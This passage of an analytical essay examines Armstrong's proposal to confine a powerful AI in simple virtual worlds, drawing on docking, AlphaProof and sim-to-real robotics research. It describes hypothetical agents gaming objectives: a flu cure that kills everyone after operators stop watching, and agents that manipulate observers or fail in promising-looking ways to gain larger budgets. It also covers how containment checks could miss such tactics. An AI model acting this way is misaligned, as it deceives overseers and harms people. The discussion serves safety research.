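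For rooms with a poor model of the patient, he tentatively suggested two approaches. The AI could write a limited subagent, which the operators would run in a real setting much like the room and stop if anything looked dangerous. This is close to the release he warned against, though the subagent would be weak. Alternatively, the AI could return a broad category of strategies that includes the best one. That seems safer, because people would choose the details, and a broad category may still be useful despite errors in the model that would ruin an exact plan.

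### A patient who might suffer

The commenters' objection that the simulated patient might be conscious becomes more serious when the operators rerun the room. Armstrong expected early runs to kill the patient. If the operators had to close 20 loopholes for each of ten cancers, 200 simulated patients would die. Resetting the room wouldn't undo any pain they had already felt.

Armstrong promised to look for safer examples and replied that deliberate torture was very unlikely, though a painful death was possible. He also knew people who might be willing to go through with it if it cured cancer worldwide. The commenter who had called the room a torture chamber admitted using "torture" loosely, but thought "extended periods of very intense pain" would be accurate unless the AI was explicitly instructed to use anaesthetic. Another commenter mentioned making the patient brain-dead, but was still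 disturbed that Armstrong had tagged his post with terms for whole-brain emulation.

Armstrong's replies don't fully answer the objection. Pain is no less bad when nobody intends it. A volunteer can agree to a brain scan, but the simulated copy would be the one to suffer, and it might change its mind. An instruction to use anaesthetic would help, but it would add another definition in which the agent might find a loophole. A brain-dead patient would probably feel nothing, but the operators couldn't tell whether a treatment damages the brain. A model of only the tumour and nearby tissue avoids the moral problem altogether, but it would miss side effects in the rest of the body.

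### Ranking drugs and breaking models

In March 2016 Armstrong suggested more modest tasks, some of which need no simulated person. The operators could give the AI a library of candidate drugs and a description of a site on a protein, and ask which drugs are likely to bind there. The answers would be true of the model, but not necessarily of real molecules. Armstrong expected that people who tested the top 1,000 would probably find one that really binds, or else discover that their models of molecular interaction are "woefully bad".

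Chemists already do something similar without a powerful AI, using docking programs that fit each molecule in a library into a three-dimensional model of a protein and score the fit. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, researchers usually concentrate on the top 0.01% or 0.001% of molecules, or fewer. In a library of 138 million, 0.001% is 1,380 molecules, so Armstrong's figure is realistic.

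*G protein-coupled receptors*, a review of drug discovery, describes a screen of that size. Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor, and 24% of the candidates they tested were active. Molecules with better docking scores were more likely to be active. In a similar screen against a melatonin receptor, 39% of the tested candidates were active. A larger library also seems to help. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports that docking 2.6 billion candidates instead of 7 million yielded more potent molecules, although only 34 molecules from the smaller library were tested.

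These results support Armstrong's suggestion, but the operators could learn little about the model from a single success among 1,000 candidates. Lyu's team estimated that about 1 in 873 molecules would bind to the dopamine receptor with an affinity of one micromolar or better, which is fairly strong. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 would have a 68% chance of containing at least one such molecule. The operators should therefore check how much better the agent's list does than a random sample.

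A long list also gives some protection against errors in the model. If a library contains 100 strong binders and 10,000 molecules that the model mistakenly rates just as highly, the agent's first choice has about a 1% chance of being a strong binder, but its top 1,000 will contain about ten. An agent that designs its own molecules could remove this protection by finding one error and listing 1,000 similar molecules that the model overrates because of it. The operators can reduce this risk by asking for molecules with very different structures.

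Armstrong's more general use for the agent was to test models to destruction. The operators give it an objective and a model of molecules, planets or a society. Most of its solutions will be reasonable, but occasionally one will be bizarre, such as setting interest rates to −1% in a model of the economy. The operators then have to decide whether the solution is a brilliant idea or the result of a flaw in the model. They might find a practical way to get the effect of negative rates, or they might patch the model and run the agent again. This seems the most convincing of Armstrong's uses, since a bizarre solution can reveal a flaw in a model even if nobody carries it out.

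Studying a powerful AI's strange solutions is usually unwise, because the AI may have designed them to influence the reader. Armstrong thought a confined agent's solutions would be safer to read, unless its world contained human-like minds. The agent might learn to manipulate those minds, and the same methods might also work on the people watching.

### A cure for flu that kills later

In Armstrong's example of a dangerous solution, an agent has to cure the flu in a model that combines biology with the spread of disease. The agent designs a virus that spreads from person to person and rewrites their DNA to make them almost immune to flu. The operators test the design, find that it works, and release the virus in the real world. A few years later, the virus eliminates flu by killing everyone.

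The incentive for such a design can be large. An agent might be given a simulated population of a million and a utility that falls with the number of flu cases over 50 years. If immunity still leaves 1% of people catching flu each year, there will be 500,000 cases. If the virus also kills everyone at the end of the third year, there will be only 30,000, so the agent prefers the deadly version. Operators who stop watching after two simulated years would see no difference between the two designs.

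Armstrong concluded that when operators find one way in which a solution works, they also have to know that it is the only way. He suggested defining death in the model and checking whether the agent achieves its goal by causing deaths. In this example, the check would work if the operators ran the simulation for more than three years. It wouldn't catch harms nobody had thought to define, such as a virus that leaves people infertile.

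A simpler world leaves less room for such plans. A docking model may contain only a molecule and a binding site, so the agent can't plan a delayed death in it, because it has no people or passing years. The drugs it finds may still be poisonous by accident, but drug developers already test new compounds for toxicity. A model that can produce a vaccine for a whole population needs bodies, contagion and time, which also let the agent plan delayed deaths.

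Armstrong warned that the danger grows as the virtual world becomes richer and more like the real one. The agent might create something in it that is dangerous for people to observe. The builder should therefore probably use the simplest world that could contain the answer. If the task is to design a drug that binds to one protein, that world would contain almost nothing about people.

### Mennen and Shah on transfer

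In the exchange under Mennen's post, Shah doubted that the AI would ignore extra computing power. He also doubted that people could use its solutions, because he found it hard to imagine a virtual world similar enough to the real one for solutions to transfer, even with some fine-tuning in the real world. Mennen agreed that this could be difficult and would limit what people could do with the AI, but he pointed out that many engineering tasks require no more explicit knowledge of physics than people already have.

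Shah replied that human designers also use a lot of common sense. Their solutions satisfy many constraints that they can't easily put into words. Thinking outside the box means discovering that one of these constraints was unnecessary, but most of them are useful because they greatly reduce the number of designs to consider. By default, these constraints wouldn't carry over into the virtual world. As evidence, he cited a published collection of anecdotes about simulated evolution.

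These positions are compatible. Engineers know the mechanics of a footbridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand. An agent told to use as little steel as possible might get every calculation right and still design a bridge with no handrail, bolts that no spanner can reach, and a deck too narrow to walk on. The operators could add the missing constraints one at a time, as they do with the patient, but they may not notice that some are missing until people are using the bridge.

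The constraints also reduce how much the agent has to search. If each of 20 constraints rules out half of the remaining designs, an agent without them has about a million times as many designs to consider. The larger search is a particular problem for an agent whose specification limits its computing steps.

### Theorem proving, where the world is exact

Mathematics is a favourable case for Mennen's approach. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs, and a central program called the kernel checks every proof. As a virtual world, Lean has explicit rules and no physics to simulate incorrectly.

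*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. Its input is the statements it still has to prove and the facts it may use. Its actions are tactics, short commands that change what remains to be proved. Each tactic carries a reward of −1, so a shorter proof earns more. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof is left, while a search program explores the possibilities. The team trained AlphaProof on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language.

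At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants get.

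People can use these proofs without adjustment, because a proof that the kernel accepts is also valid outside the computer. Any error comes from the translation of the problem. Some of the automatic translations were unfaithful to the originals. This did no harm in training, because they were still valid exercises, but someone who wanted to use the result would have a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Experts therefore translated the Olympiad problems by hand.

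Even math problems can have the unstated constraints Shah describes. If a problem asks for all functions with a certain property, "all functions with that property" is formally correct but worthless. The team avoided such answers by having a language model propose hundreds of specific ones. AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones, then tried to prove the right ones.

Another obvious way to cheat in Lean is to use its placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof. The training environment rejects any tactic that leaves the placeholder in, and the kernel checks the finished proof. These checks prevent this kind of cheating for every theorem, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a simulated patient is well.

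AlphaProof therefore supports Mennen's claim in mathematics, where people can state exactly what they want and a machine can check the answer. It isn't evidence for or against Armstrong's hopes for the agent's motives, because AlphaProof is a trained network and the experiments didn't test whether it would use an opportunity outside Lean.

### Robots, where the world is approximate

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter AI model to control robot arms. In each round the model receives camera images, reasons in words, and chooses the next position of the arm's gripper. It learned by trial and error in simulators, without demonstrations. In the first simulator its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. After more training on two tasks in another simulator, it picked up an object in 71.2% of attempts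 and lined up three blocks in 78.8%.

The team then had it do both tasks with a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the original model failed in all of them. If its success rates had carried over unchanged, it would have succeeded in about 22, so the loss is about 14 percentage points. That loss could be due to chance, because with so few trials the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the real robot runs from about 42% to 75%.

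Other recent results are less encouraging. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a policy that learned from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and succeeded in 35% of trials on a real arm. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) reports a severe gap between an agent trained in simulation and one trained on the real system. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), several methods did well in simulation but failed to transfer reliably. Policies that did transfer often had lower success rates in simulation than in reality, because the researchers had varied the simulated conditions so widely. A score in simulation can therefore overstate or understate real performance.

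Shah doubted that even fine-tuning in the real world would be enough. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Its method trains a model of the robot's surroundings in simulation, then uses real data to correct the model's predictions of movement. On two handling tasks and two walking tasks, it improved faster and more reliably than earlier reinforcement learning methods for fine-tuning. But it leaves the model's estimates of reward and long-term value unchanged, which can limit further progress, and it still needs a simulation covering a broad range of situations. *World Models* (2026), a survey, lists the gap between simulation and reality among the most significant practical obstacles.

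A neural network can also learn the virtual world from recordings. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 30,110 hours of robot data to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. Robot policies' success rates in this learned world correlated at 0.99 with their success rates in a conventional physics simulator. This compares the learned world with another simulator, not with real robots. A high correlation also doesn't mean the rates agree. If three policies succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in one world, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the other, the correlation is perfect but every rate differs by 20 points.

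A learned world can still be an exact virtual world in Armstrong's sense, because the network's weights and a fixed source of randomness determine every image. But nobody can read its rules, so when an agent finds a surprising solution, the operators can't easily tell whether it has exploited an error in the network.

The robot experiments qualify Mennen's argument. Picking up a block requires no new physics, but a simulator only approximates the friction, cameras and motors of a particular robot. The experiments also show one way to supply the common sense that Shah said was missing. When researchers paired a familiar scene with a new instruction, the success rate of an earlier model that had learned from demonstrations fell from 96.9% to 0.75%. The rate for the model of Tang and colleagues fell only from 74.4% to 57.4%, perhaps because it had kept the original model's ability to understand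 instructions.

That ability came from training on human knowledge before the model entered any simulator. This is a drawback for confinement, because such a model probably knows a lot about people and computers, and nobody can write down its goal. For harder tasks, such as choosing a chemical to test whether a solution is alkaline, the model still needed the researchers to describe the robot and the task in detail before it succeeded.

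In all these robot experiments, the trained agent itself then acted in the real world. Armstrong instead wanted people to study a solution and apply it themselves, which would let them notice a missing handrail. This approach would be slow and awkward for a skill that consists of thousands of small movements.

### What fixed memory and computation cost

An agent with fixed limits will sometimes fail where a larger one would succeed, as in the lock world. Researchers have measured similar losses in performance in systems that learn.

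In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave agents 500 units of memory. One agent had to divide its memory between a model of a corridor and a plan for reaching a goal there. It couldn't look far enough ahead when the plan had too little memory, and it couldn't predict the results of its moves when the model had too little. It generally did best with a roughly equal split.

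Another agent collected objects on an endless grid, where two kinds of object swapped values every 150,000 steps. It divided its network between lasting knowledge and knowledge of the current situation. It earned about 0.2 reward per step with an equal division, and about 0.3 with only 10% for lasting knowledge. An agent with a larger network and far more room for past experiences, nearly 9,000 units in all, earned about 0.3 however it divided its network. The small agent could therefore lose a third of that reward by dividing its network poorly, but it recovered almost all of it by using its memory well. The small agent also adapted faster than the large one when the values changed, because it replaced outdated experiences sooner.

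Limits on computation had a much larger effect on the robot model of Tang and colleagues. At its low setting, the model produced about 860 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning per move instead of 3,230, and its success rate in the first simulator fell from 74.4% to 21.9%. A permanent limit might reduce the success rate less, because the model had trained only at the higher setting and might have learned to reason more briefly if trained at the lower one.

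It was also limited by its memory, which kept the whole of each attempt in a record of at most 256,000 tokens. It ran out of space in 19% of attempts at one group of tasks and 33% of attempts at a group of longer tasks. Those attempts made up about half of its failures in the first group and 70% in the second, though more memory would not have made all of them succeed.

Hubert and colleagues' results show how much extra computing power can recover. They measured computing power in TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

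| Average computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | University contest problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

On the university problems, 360 times as much computing raised the share AlphaProof solved by 11.5 percentage points, and a further 1,000-fold increase raised it by another 16.7. Part of the second gain came from training on variations of each problem, which AlphaProof did only with the two largest budgets. Even with 500 TPU days, it left 44% of these problems unsolved.

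Letting an agent learn for longer under the same limits may not close the gap between what it earns and what it could earn with perfect knowledge of whatever it is trying to learn. This gap is called regret. In the usual theory, regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that try to earn the highest average reward with limited computation. Such agents can use only a limited amount of information, so their regret per step typically stays above zero.

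Instead, the operators can raise the limits between runs, which in Armstrong's scheme means writing a new specification and starting a new agent. The old agent gains nothing from the change if its goal concerns only its own virtual world.

A trained agent might not have that goal. If the operators grant more memory whenever a run ends in a promising failure, and keep training the same network, they may teach it to fail in ways that look promising. They can avoid this by fixing the limits for a series of runs in advance. In the lock world, they could plan to run agents with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps on the same lock, and complete all three runs even if the first agent opens it. Then no agent could get a larger budget for its successors by failing.
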